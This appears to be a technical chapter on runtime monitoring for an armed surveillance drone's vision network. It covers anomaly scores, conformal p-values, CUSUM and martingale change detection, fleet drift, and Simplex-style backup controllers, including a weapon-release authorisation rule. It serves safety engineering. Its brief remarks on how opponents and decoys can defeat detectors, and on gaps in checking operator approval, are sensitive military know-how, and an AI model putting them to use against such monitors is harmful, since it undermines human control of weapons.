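| Energy | Raw class scores | None | Negligible |
| Mahalanobis | Feature vector | Labelled training pictures, used once to fit the averages and C | A small matrix calculation for each class |
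| Nearest neighbour | Feature vector | Stored feature vectors | About 20 million multiplications to search 40,000 vectors of 512 numbers |
| Ensemble | Several complete networks | Training data for every member | One full network pass per member |
| Reconstruction | None | Unlabelled normal pictures | One pass through the second network |

The 40,000 stored vectors would take up about 82 megabytes. A builder still has to time the detector on the drone's own computer, because Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case. They also consider common ensemble-based approximations adequate for verification but insufficient for most safety-critical use during operation.

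### Converting a score into a p-value

A Mahalanobis score of 16 means little on its own, and it can't be compared with an energy score of −4. A conformal p-value solves this by ranking the new score against the scores of the calibration set. With n calibration scores,

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (n + 1)

Suppose the builder has 999 calibration scores and 4 of them are at least as high as the new frame's score. Then p = (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. Each added 1 counts the new frame itself.

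The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 999 calibration frames and the new frame were equally likely to arrive in any order. A normal new frame is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores, so its chance of ranking in the top five is at most 5 in 1,000. This holds for any scoring formula, even a poor one. A p-value of 0.005 therefore means that a normal frame would score this high at most 0.5% of the time, not that this frame has a 0.5% chance of being normal.

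At an alarm level of 0.01, a drone that processes ten frames a second will raise an average of 360 false alarms an hour (0.01 × 36,000 frames), or one every ten seconds, in a flight where nothing is wrong. Because neighbouring frames look alike, the alarms will tend to come in bursts.

The figure of 360 false alarms an hour is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. With 999 calibration frames, the true false-alarm rate for a given set typically falls between about 0.7% and 1.3%, or roughly 250 to 470 false alarms an hour. To average one false alarm an hour, the builder would need an alarm level of 1 in 36,000. The smallest p-value that 999 calibration scores can produce is 0.001, so an alarm at that level would never sound. The builder would need at least 35,999 calibration frames, or a method that combines scores over time.

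Several things can break exchangeability in the field:

- **Calibration frames from one video.** At ten frames a second, 999 consecutive frames cover 100 seconds of a single flight. They hold far less variety than 999 frames from different flights, so ordinary frames from the next flight may look extreme.
- **Reused training pictures.** The network fits the pictures it trained on unusually closely, so their scores tend to be too low and new normal frames rank too high.
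- **A new season, region or camera.** All the scores may rise together. The monitor has then detected a real change, but 1% no longer describes how often it interrupts the operator without need.
- **A software update.** The old calibration scores came from a different network.
- **An opponent's choices.** Someone who controls what the drone sees can search for inputs that score low.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A randomly generated score would also give 360 false alarms an hour, but it would catch only 1% of unfamiliar frames.

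### Several objects and other sensors

A frame from the drone may show five familiar trucks and one vehicle that was not in any training picture. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a vehicle 40 pixels square fills less than 0.1% of the picture, so it may barely affect a score for the whole frame. Fresh snow raises that score even if the network recognises every vehicle.

An object detector therefore needs a score for each box it draws. One design in the York review takes the detector's internal values inside each box from the layers most sensitive to unfamiliar data. It joins these values into one list and passes it to a small second network, which scores the object. The designers had to train this second network on examples of unfamiliar data, for which they used adversarially altered versions of familiar pictures.

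Scoring each box also creates more chances for a false alarm. With 20 boxes in a frame and an alarm level of 0.01 for each, the expected number of false alarms rises from 360 an hour to 7,200. Dividing the level by 20, to 0.0005, keeps the chance of a false alarm in a given frame at or below 1%, but requires at least 1,999 calibration scores. Those scores must come from boxes, not whole frames, and should include small, distant vehicles as well as large ones.

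Box scores can't reveal an object that the network never boxed. Semantic segmentation can avoid this problem because it assigns a class to every pixel. An open-world version also gives each pixel an unfamiliarity score, so it can flag a strange obstacle that fits none of the network's classes. This produces about two million scores per frame, which other software must group into objects before anyone can act on them.

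An infrared camera records heat, so a known object can look unfamiliar when temperatures change. The same truck looks different after a cold night and after an hour's drive. Around dawn and dusk, a vehicle and the ground may reach similar temperatures, which makes the vehicle's outline fade. Many infrared cameras also rescale brightness automatically, so a fire at the edge of the picture can darken everything else. Each of these effects can raise a known truck's anomaly score. A builder can keep separate calibration sets for different times of day and record the camera's gain setting with every frame.

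Radar measures echoes by range, angle and speed. An echo that bounces off a building can make a vehicle appear where there is none. Changing the radar's operating mode alters the data even if the scene stays the same, so each mode needs its own calibration set. Some problems don't require a learned detector. Jamming, for instance, often raises the receiver's noise level, which the monitor can compare with a fixed limit.

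There is much less evidence for these sensors than for ordinary photographs. Hodge and colleagues point out that the existing benchmark frameworks cover images and that other domains still need standard baselines.

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues explain in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that checking one source is not enough when a system combines sensors. Checking the sources together requires data fusion, which can introduce its own errors. Suppose the camera shows a moving launcher and the infrared sensor shows no engine heat. Moving launchers are common in the camera data, and cold objects are common in the infrared data, so neither sensor's anomaly score rises. A combined score could flag the mismatch, which might mean the launcher is a towed decoy. But a real launcher can produce an equally unusual pair if the infrared image arrives half a second late. Keeping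 the separate scores alongside the combined one would help an engineer tell these cases apart.

### Results for near and far inputs

Researchers divide unfamiliar inputs into far ones, which look very different from the training data, and near ones, which resemble it. For a network that knows military vehicles, a page of text would be far, and a known launcher on a new chassis would be near. The first version of *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, defined near datasets as differing from the training data only in the classes they show, and far datasets as also differing obviously in style.

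*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to about 40 methods. One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Photographs of other objects served as near inputs, and digits, textures and scenery served as far ones. Another test used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The figures below are AUROC percentages, which give the chance that a random unfamiliar picture scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50.

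| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH removes most of the values in a late layer before computing a score. It did best of these five on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found no method that did best on every test. Mahalanobis distance was barely better than guessing on near-ImageNet inputs, but a variant that accounts for a picture's distance from the training data as a whole reached 77.0.

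Detectors scored lower on the near ImageNet test sets than on the far ones partly because of how the sets were chosen. With 1,000 classes, the researchers couldn't divide the sets by meaning, so they divided them by how difficult they were for existing detectors. On CIFAR-10, where the sets were divided by the content of the pictures, the gap was only about two to six points for all five methods.

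Training the ImageNet network with AugMix, which randomly alters and blends copies of the training pictures, also raised ASH's near result from 78.2 to 82.2. On CIFAR-10, a method that trained the network with additional pictures of irrelevant objects reached 94.8 on near inputs. For the drone, that would mean collecting pictures of tractors, buses and cranes and training the network to give them low confidence scores.

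These tests don't penalise a detector for flagging a familiar object in bad conditions. Zhang and colleagues added a harder test in which blurred or restyled pictures of known classes count as familiar, and every current approach performed poorly on it. A drone that has to recognise a known truck through haze faces this harder problem.

More recent work shows that a better classifier can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) examines networks from torchvision, a public library of ready-trained models. The later versions labelled familiar pictures more accurately but were significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. The paper traces the drop to how the newer training recipes affect the largest raw score, and proposes corrections. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, 2026) compares 21 detectors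 on 56 ImageNet networks of a single design. The results depended strongly on the combination of detector and training method. A supplier's update could therefore improve the drone's labels while weakening its monitor.

Large pretrained models may help with near inputs. Hodge and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which CLIP, a model that links pictures to text, detected near inputs with over 90% accuracy when given only the names of the unfamiliar classes. Someone has to supply those names beforehand, so the method is better suited to new objects that people expect, such as a vehicle seen at a parade, than to unexpected ones. Hodge and colleagues still regard the gap between near and far detection as an open problem.

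### When no learner can succeed

Better methods may narrow that gap, but there is a limit to what any method can do. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied a learner that sees n familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. It must produce a rule h that gives each input a known class or rejects it as unfamiliar. If a share α of the inputs in the field is unfamiliar, the rule's expected loss is

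R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is the loss on familiar inputs and R_out the loss on unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable over a set of possible situations if a single algorithm gets as close as we like to the lowest possible loss in every one of them as n grows.

If the set contains every possible situation, detection is not learnable by any non-trivial family of rules. The proof relies on overlap, where the same picture can come from either source. Suppose that inflatable decoys look exactly like launchers from above, and that launchers make up 20% of familiar pictures and decoys 20% of unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that the rule handles everything else perfectly and that each error has a loss of 1. Accepting the look-alikes then gives a loss of 0.2α, and rejecting them gives a loss of 0.2(1 − α).

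If α is 0.1, accepting costs 0.02 and rejecting costs 0.18. If α is 0.9, the costs are the other way round. The training pictures are the same in both cases, because they contain no decoys, so the learner can't tell which rule to choose. A million more pictures of launchers wouldn't help. Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that every learnable case must meet:

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

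Here "min" means the lowest value that the rules can approach. In effect, a single rule must be nearly the best on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. With the decoys, the right side is zero, but the left side is above zero for any α between 0 and 1.

Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result for situations in which no picture can come from both sources, under conditions that many ordinary neural networks meet. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showing that detection is still not learnable when any rule is allowed and the number of examples needed can vary from one situation to another. However many pictures the learner has seen, infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar fit them.

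Detection becomes possible once the builder can justify a restriction. The most useful restriction is a gap, where every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one. The learner that Garov and Chaudhuri propose then accepts any input within τ of a training example, which is nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and as examples accumulate, the accepted region covers nearly all familiar inputs. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known maximum size, a fixed number of examples is enough for any required accuracy. Fang and colleagues had already shown that nearest-neighbour detection can succeed with such a gap. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a journal version of their work, also found learnable cases when success is measured by AUROC.

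Another positive result applies when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet this condition, but even a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 256^150,528 possible values. The theorem guarantees success only as the number of training examples grows without limit, so it is little help to a builder who has 40,000 examples.

The drone's detector relies on a gap between familiar and unfamiliar vehicles in the features it uses. Builders cannot measure that gap for vehicles they have never seen, but they can leave out one known vehicle type at a time, retrain the network, and measure how far the missing type lands from the rest. A wide gap in every trial supports using a distance score, but only for new vehicles that differ as much as those left out. Fang and colleagues note that unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones may overlap with them, and leave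 open when such inputs can be detected. Enemies try to create this overlap with decoys and camouflage.

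## Detecting gradual or sudden change over time

A threshold applied to each frame separately takes no account of earlier frames. If thin haze raises every score slightly, no frame may cross the threshold, even though hundreds of slightly high scores in a row would be very unlikely in clear air. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the mean of a normally distributed score with standard deviation 1 rises by 0.1 at observation 500. The change is not visible in a plot of the scores, but a running total of the evidence revealed it 60 observations later. A lower alarm threshold would have caught it sooner but would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

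### The CUSUM rule

That running total is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It needs two probability densities, f₀ for scores in normal operation and f₁ for scores after the change. Each score x contributes a log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ(x) = log( f₁(x) / f₀(x) )

The ratio is positive when x is more likely after the change than before it. Its average is negative before the change and positive afterwards, so the sum of all ratios so far, L(t), tends to fall until the change and rise from then on. The evidence for a change is the height of L(t) above its lowest point:

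S(t) = L(t) − min L(k), for k from 0 to t

If a new score takes L to a new low, S is zero. Otherwise S moves by exactly ℓ(x). One line covers both cases:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ℓ(x_t)), with S(0) = 0

The monitor raises an alert when S reaches a threshold b. It needs to store only one number between frames, and a long normal flight can't build up a large negative total that later evidence would have to cancel.

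Suppose the builder rescales the drone's anomaly score so that normal frames have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and wants to detect a rise in the mean to 1. For normal distributions,

ℓ(x) = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5

Scores of 0.3, −0.6, 1.4, 0.9 and 2.1 add −0.2, −1.1, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.6 to S, which becomes 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.9 in turn.

The mean time to a false alarm is at least e^b frames, which for b = 12 is about 163,000 frames, or 4.5 hours at ten frames a second. After the change, S rises by 0.5 a frame on average, so it reaches the threshold in roughly 12 / 0.5 = 24 frames, or 2.4 seconds. A single-frame threshold would have to be about 4.4 to give one false alarm per 163,000 frames. Detecting the same change with that threshold would take an average of 2,700 frames, or four and a half minutes.

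Raising the alarm threshold b by 2.3 makes the guaranteed time between false alarms ten times longer and adds only about five frames of detection delay. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Gary Lorden's work in statistics, recounts his 1971 proof that CUSUM's worst-case average delay is close to the shortest possible when false alarms are rare. The proof assumes that the scores are independent and their distributions are known, and neither assumption holds for a drone flying over a road.

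### When the CUSUM's assumptions fail

The builder has to choose f₁ before seeing the change. If the mean rises only to 0.4, x − 0.5 still averages −0.1, S keeps dropping back to zero, and an alert takes about 50 seconds on average instead of 2.4. S also stays near zero if the scores fall, as they could when the camera freezes on a familiar image, so the builder needs a second CUSUM for downward changes. Other versions try many possible f₁ and either take the best fit or average over them. Xie and colleagues point out that these versions generally can't be updated from one stored number, but builders can limit the computation by searching only a window of recent frames.

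Errors in f₀ also affect the false alarm rate. The 4.5-hour guarantee is conservative, and a standard approximation puts the actual average time between false alarms in this example near 29 hours. But if the calibration frames were slightly too easy and the true normal mean is 0.2 rather than 0, the same approximation gives 25 minutes.

Correlation between neighbouring frames can cause even more false alarms. In an extreme case, the score might stay the same for ten frames and then jump to a new value. A normal score of 1.7 would then add 1.2 to the running total ten times, enough to take it from zero to the alarm threshold of 12. About 4.5% of normal scores are that high, so false alarms would come at least once every 22 seconds on average. Scoring one frame a second would remove this correlation, but the detection delay would grow to 24 seconds, in which the drone flies 480 metres. The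 builder can instead keep every frame and compute the likelihood of each score given the scores before it, but this requires a model of how normal scores follow one another.

Another solution is to treat a whole flight as one observation. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, smooths the scores over 50 steps, takes the highest value from each run, and uses those values from normal runs to set the threshold. For the drone, a false-alarm rate of 1% per flight would require at least 99 normal flights. According to the study, hardware wear and changing conditions can still make later runs unlike the calibration runs.

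### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale accumulates evidence of change without requiring f₀ or f₁. It uses the conformal p-values that rank each new frame against the calibration set. Its value is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at fair odds on each p-value before seeing it. While the frames stay normal, the p-values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. If the gambler's wealth grows large, the new frames probably no longer resemble the calibration set.

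A bet is a function h(p) that averages 1 over the range from 0 to 1, and each p-value multiplies the gambler's wealth by h(p). One bet on small p-values is

h(p) = 0.5 / √p

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 reduces it to 71% of its previous value. After p-values of 0.5, 0.8, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, a starting wealth of 1 has grown to about 25.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the guarantee that, for exchangeable data, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. If the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. A CUSUM has a weaker guarantee, because it will eventually raise a false alarm and controls only the average time until that happens. The martingale also suits builders who can't describe the change beforehand, which is the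 usual situation in practice according to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017).

The classic version adds each new frame to the comparison set. After a change, the set fills with changed frames, so later ones start to look ordinary. A fixed calibration set avoids this, but the gambler can then profit from chance quirks of that set, which causes false alarms. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on a remedy that charges the gambler for each bet, based on how far the calibration set might misrepresent normal operation. With 1,000 calibration frames and 95% confidence, that margin is about 0.043, so the gambler profits only if the p-values average more than 0.043 away from 0.5. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead derives the exact distribution of the next frame's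 rank from the ranks so far.

A long quiet period can also delay detection of a later change, because the gambler loses money on bets placed while nothing is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested the shift used in the CUSUM example, from mean 0 to mean 1. The older fixed-set method had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations. Liu and colleagues' method splits the starting money among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time, so the one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. When the shift came after 4,000 normal observations, this method caught 90% of shifts within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the older one.

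On photographs, with 8,000 clean pictures before the damaged ones, the median delays were 51 and 245. Liu and colleagues also proved that some growth in delay is unavoidable for any detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Applying the method to the drone is still difficult because the theory assumes independent observations and computing time grows slightly faster than the square of their number. The longest run with a reported timing had 12,000 observations, which would be 20 minutes of the drone's video.

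### The 2020 vehicle experiments

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) applied martingales to simulated cars. In their first experiment, a network estimated the distance to a stopped car from 20 images a second, and a controller applied the brakes. The training images had a rain setting between 0 and 20, on a scale up to 100. The rain stayed in that range in 108 of the 200 test runs and rose above it in the other 92. The rain affected only the images, not the road's grip, but in one run the distance error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

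The study compared two detectors. One used an autoencoder to reconstruct each frame several times with random variations, converted the reconstruction errors into p-values, and fed the logarithm of the resulting martingale into a CUSUM-style total. The other gave each frame one p-value, based on how far its features lay from a central point, and computed a martingale over the last 5, 10 or 20 frames. The window was necessary because the frames were correlated, so a martingale over all past frames would have kept growing in normal driving. But the window also removed the formal guarantee, since the p-values within it need not be independent.

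Neither detector missed any of the 92 runs with heavy rain. Depending on the settings, they raised between zero and two false alarms in the 108 normal runs, with average detection delays of 12 to 21 frames (0.6 to 1.04 seconds). These results probably overstate performance, because Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings with short delays and don't describe using separate runs for that search. On a desktop computer, the windowed detector took about 2 milliseconds a frame. The autoencoder took 37 milliseconds with ten variations. With twenty it took 75, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames.

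In the second experiment, black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving car. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. The images alone weren't enough to distinguish the harmful attacks from the harmless ones. The paper gives no count of false alarms on unpainted roads.

Anyone reusing the design should change its p-value formula, which omits the 1 usually added to both the numerator and the denominator. Without it, a frame that scores above every calibration frame gets p = 0, which makes the return from a bet on small p-values infinite.

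Later work tried to use the correlation between frames instead of working around it. *CODiT* (2022) trains a model on short sequences, then checks whether the model responds to changes in a sequence's timing as it did in training. It computes several p-values for each sequence and combines them. Using more p-values improves detection but increases computing time proportionally.

### Present, recent and predicted windows

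No single time window suits every change. Hodge and colleagues contrast a robot in a warehouse where the lights suddenly fail with a farm robot whose crops slowly grow. In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) propose running three monitors together, for the present, the near past and the near future. They reason that a well-designed system can survive one wrong output, so persistent errors matter more. The drone's planner, for example, ignores a single wrong label and turns only after ten in a row.

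| Window | Check on the drone | What it can catch | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Is this frame's brightness within the tested range? | A camera that suddenly goes dark | Misses small changes spread over many frames |
| Recent | Has the CUSUM reached 12, or has the label switched four times in ten frames? | Gathering haze, an unstable label | Needs time to collect evidence |
| Predicted | At the present rate, will brightness leave the tested range within five seconds? | Dusk, or smoke ahead | A passing shadow looks like the start of a trend |

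Kaakai and Raffi report results only for the present window. An independent French laboratory tested this window on 11,000 images of car-part welds, some blurred or with altered brightness. It detected 90% to 100% of the badly disturbed images, depending on the type of disturbance, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. The other two windows were still in development, so Kaakai and Raffi argue for combining all three without measurements to support it.

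### Slow change across a fleet

Some changes are too slow or too faint for one drone to detect. A CUSUM tuned to a rise of only 0.1 in the mean score gains 0.005 per independent score, so it needs about 2,400 of them to reach 12. If a flight supplies the equivalent of 20 independent scores because most of its frames look alike, one drone flying once a day would need 120 days. A fleet of 40 that pools its logs would need three days, though probably more in practice, because drones that fly on the same day share the same weather.

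Pooling can also hide a fault. If a worn lens raises one drone's mean score by 2, the average for the fleet of 40 rises by only 0.05. The analysts need totals for each drone as well as for the fleet. They also need logs of the camera's serial number, the software version, the place and the weather, so that they can regroup the data when something changes.

Seasonal changes make it difficult to choose reference data. Comparing January flights with earlier January flights prevents an alarm at every first snow, but a fleet in its first winter has none to compare with. Comparing each week with the week before doesn't require data from earlier winters, but it can hide steady drift. If a mean rises by 0.05 standard deviations a week, no single week's change looks alarming, but after a year the mean has moved by 2.6 standard deviations. The original calibration set should stay in use alongside any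 seasonal one.

New camouflage may not raise any score, because a vehicle that the network fails to box gets no score. It may still change the mix of labels, which Naveed and colleagues call label drift. Suppose the drones used to detect three launchers per flight in one district and now detect one, while the number of trucks detected stays the same. The launchers may be hidden under new netting or may have left, and analysts need a separate source, such as radar or ground reports, to tell which.

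### Estimating accuracy without labels

According to Naveed and colleagues, true labels are often missing during operation, so operators use drift as a proxy for lost accuracy. The evidence for this proxy is mixed. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), a martingale's wealth began to rise sharply soon after a change and eventually reached about 10^70. It grew fastest for the algorithm whose accuracy suffered most. But in one simulation of changing class proportions in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), only a small fraction of the martingales detected a shift that cut accuracy by more than 10%. The absence of an alarm from a martingale is therefore weak evidence that the network is still accurate.

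When the mix of conditions changes but vehicles look the same within each condition, the builder can reweight old test results. If the network scored 95% in clear weather and 70% in snow, and 80% of the new frames show snow and the rest show clear weather, the estimated accuracy is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 70 = 75%. New camouflage would make this figure wrong, because the snow tests never included it.

A second sensor provides a lower limit on error that doesn't depend on past tests. If the camera and infrared networks disagree on 12% of vehicles, at least one is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 12%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit, because the networks can agree and both be wrong.

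Even a few true labels help if analysts choose the cases at random. If they check 200 boxes and find 170 correct, accuracy is about 85%, give or take five points. Using only labels from vehicles that the drone followed or attacked would bias the estimate, because they leave out everything it ignored. To count missed vehicles, analysts also have to search random whole frames. Late labels add another bias if the easy cases come back first, because the newest flights then look more accurate than they were. Analysts can avoid this by waiting until nearly all of a week's labels have arrived.

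### A broken sensor or a changed environment

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two martingales to narrow down the cause of a problem. One uses only the inputs, while the other also uses the true labels and adapts to mild changes in the inputs. If only the second raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and labels has changed. In the paper's hypothetical example, a new microbe makes sepsis more severe in children, while the ages of the patients stay the same. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have moved too far from the training data for the method to adapt. For the drone, the diagnosis would be late because the labels would arrive late. The result also wouldn't distinguish a dirty lens from fog, because both change the inputs.

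Separating those two takes a comparison in which either the camera or the scene stays fixed:

| Check | Suggests a broken sensor | Suggests a changed environment | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly a second drone over the same road | Only the first drone's scores are high | Both drones' scores are high | Both cameras may share a defect |
| Swap the two drones' cameras | The high scores move with the camera | Both drones still score high | Refitting the camera may cure a loose connection |
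| Photograph a printed test card before launch | The card looks different from its first picture | The card looks the same | Some faults appear only with vibration or cold |
| Turn the drone in flight | A smear stays on the same pixels | The pattern moves with the ground | Fog and an unfocused lens both blur the whole picture |

A lone drone in the air can use only the last check, so its alert should list the cause as unknown until someone can inspect the camera. Comparing drones can also fail if blown sand scratches every lens in the fleet over the same month, because all the scores rise together and the environment looks like the cause. The test card would show that the cameras had changed.

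## Checking actions against safety rules and switching to a backup

The detectors described so far all need examples of normal operation, but a monitor that checks actions against written limits does not. If the drone must stay inside its search area, the monitor only has to compare the drone's position with a map, which works as well over snow as over summer farmland. Engineers call this runtime verification. Software checks one run of a system, as it happens, against a precise statement of what the system must or must not do.

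For the drone, the limits might look like this (the values are illustrative):

| Limit | Rule | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Stay inside the search area | Position and a map |
| Speed | Fly no faster than 25 m/s | A speed measurement |
| Separation | Stay at least 30 m from other aircraft | Both aircraft's positions |
| Time | Land within 40 minutes of launch | A clock |
| Authority | Release a weapon only if the operator approved that target in the last 60 seconds | A log of approvals |

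Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write each rule as a quantity that must never fall below zero. For two aircraft in formation at the same altitude, one of their examples is

φ = √((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0

where the square root gives the distance in metres between the leader (L) and the wingman (W). At 42 metres apart, φ is 12. At 25 metres it is −5, and the wingman has broken the rule.

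Checking whether an operator has authorised an attack is harder than checking a distance. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a truck, and the drone's tracking software then switches to the car behind it. The log still contains a valid approval, so the monitor raises no alert.

### Rules that refer to time

Some rules cover a sequence of events, such as "turn for home within ten seconds of losing the radio link". Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a notation for such rules. Its two main operators are G, for "always", and F, for "eventually", and each can take a time window. If d is a vehicle's distance from a boundary, the rule that it must stay at least 500 metres away from time 0 to time T is

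G_[0,T] (d ≥ 500)

The logic also gives a margin, called robustness. For an "always" rule, the margin is the smallest gap between the measurements and the limit. If the limit is 500 metres and the vehicle's distances are 900, 700 and 540 metres, the margin is 40 metres. A last reading of 460 metres would make the margin −40 metres, meaning the vehicle had come 40 metres too close.

For an "eventually" rule, the margin is the largest value in the window, because the vehicle has to meet the condition only once. The rule about the radio link becomes

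G (link lost → F_[0,10] heading home)

When the link fails, the monitor can't determine whether the drone will comply. It has to wait until the drone turns or ten seconds pass, and by then the drone may already have broken the rule. To leave time to respond, a builder could add a warning at, say, seven seconds.

The 40-metre margin has a similar weakness. The vehicle moved 160 metres closer between its last two readings, so moving that far again would take it to 380 metres. The rule still holds at 540 metres, but the vehicle may already be unable to stop in time.

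### The parts of a Simplex system

Runtime assurance adds a response to the check by having a monitor hand control from a complex controller to a simpler, trusted one before the vehicle breaks a safety limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper and quote a later description of the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity".

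A Simplex system has four parts:

1. **Complex controller.** This does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it. It may be a neural network or a human pilot. It issues a desired command, u_des.
2. **Monitor.** This measures the vehicle's state, and often the desired command too, and checks whether a switching condition holds.
3. **Trusted backup.** This is a simpler controller that keeps the vehicle safe, such as a program that brakes to a hover. It issues a backup command, u_b.
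4. **Switch.** This sends the vehicle u_b if the switching condition holds and u_des otherwise.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the safety proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. This is useful for a drone whose network receives regular updates. Their argument assumes that the limits, the vehicle's dynamics and the backup stay the same. They also warn that although runtime assurance can increase confidence in a system, engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller itself.

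The builder also has to decide when the backup should return control. If the complex controller takes over as soon as the drone is back inside the limit, it may steer the drone straight toward the limit again, and control will flip back and forth. This switching, called chattering, can wear out motors and interrupt onboard equipment. A latched design avoids it by keeping the backup in charge until the drone meets a separate release condition, such as flying away from the boundary for five seconds.

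Active set invariance filtering avoids abrupt switches by changing the command as little as possible. It chooses the safe command u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², the squared difference from the desired command. If the network commands full speed towards the boundary, the filter might reduce this to half speed. This is smoother than switching to full braking, but it generally needs more computation and a mathematical model of how the vehicle responds to commands.

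### Why the switch comes before the limit

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second. The monitor and controls take two seconds to respond, and the aircraft loses another 300 metres while it pulls out of the dive. The lowest safe switching height is

h = speed × delay + height lost in recovery = 100 × 2 + 300 = 500 metres

If the monitor waited until 400 metres to act, the aircraft would have 200 metres left after the delay, but the recovery needs 300. At 400 metres the aircraft is undamaged and has broken no rule, but it can no longer avoid a crash.

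Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states within the limits from safe states, from which the vehicle can stay within them. A vehicle that approaches a wall at speed v and can brake at rate a needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop. For a drone flying at 20 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s², that distance is 50 metres, and a half-second delay brings it to 60. At 40 m/s, the total is 220 metres, so a fixed buffer around the search area would be too small at high speed or needlessly large at low speed.

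The monitor must switch to the backup earlier to allow for measurement errors and the time between checks. If the aircraft's altitude reading could be 20 metres too high and the monitor checks it every tenth of a second, the switching height rises from 500 metres to 530. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a general version of this correction, which shrinks the region of recoverable states by a margin based on the fastest possible rate of change and the time between checks.

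For a complicated vehicle, engineers may not be able to find a formula for that region. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that a fixed approximation takes little computation to check but tends to be too cautious. The monitor can instead simulate the recovery during flight. Before accepting a command, it predicts where the command would take the vehicle and simulates the backup from there. It accepts the command only if the recovery breaks no limits and ends somewhere the vehicle can remain, such as a hover or a circling path. However, the simulation's errors can grow the further ahead it runs.

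*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that simulation can also remove the need to prove in advance that the backup works. The monitor checks every recovery plan before relying on it, and if the backup can't find a new safe plan, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. Such a proof depends on an accurate model of the aircraft, and an F-16 with a damaged wing might not be able to fly the plan.

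### The F-16 ground-collision system

The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. Its "complex controller" is the pilot, who may lose consciousness in a tight turn or become disoriented. Crashes in which the aircraft flies into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

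The software uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict the path a recovery would take. If that path, with a safety buffer, would meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

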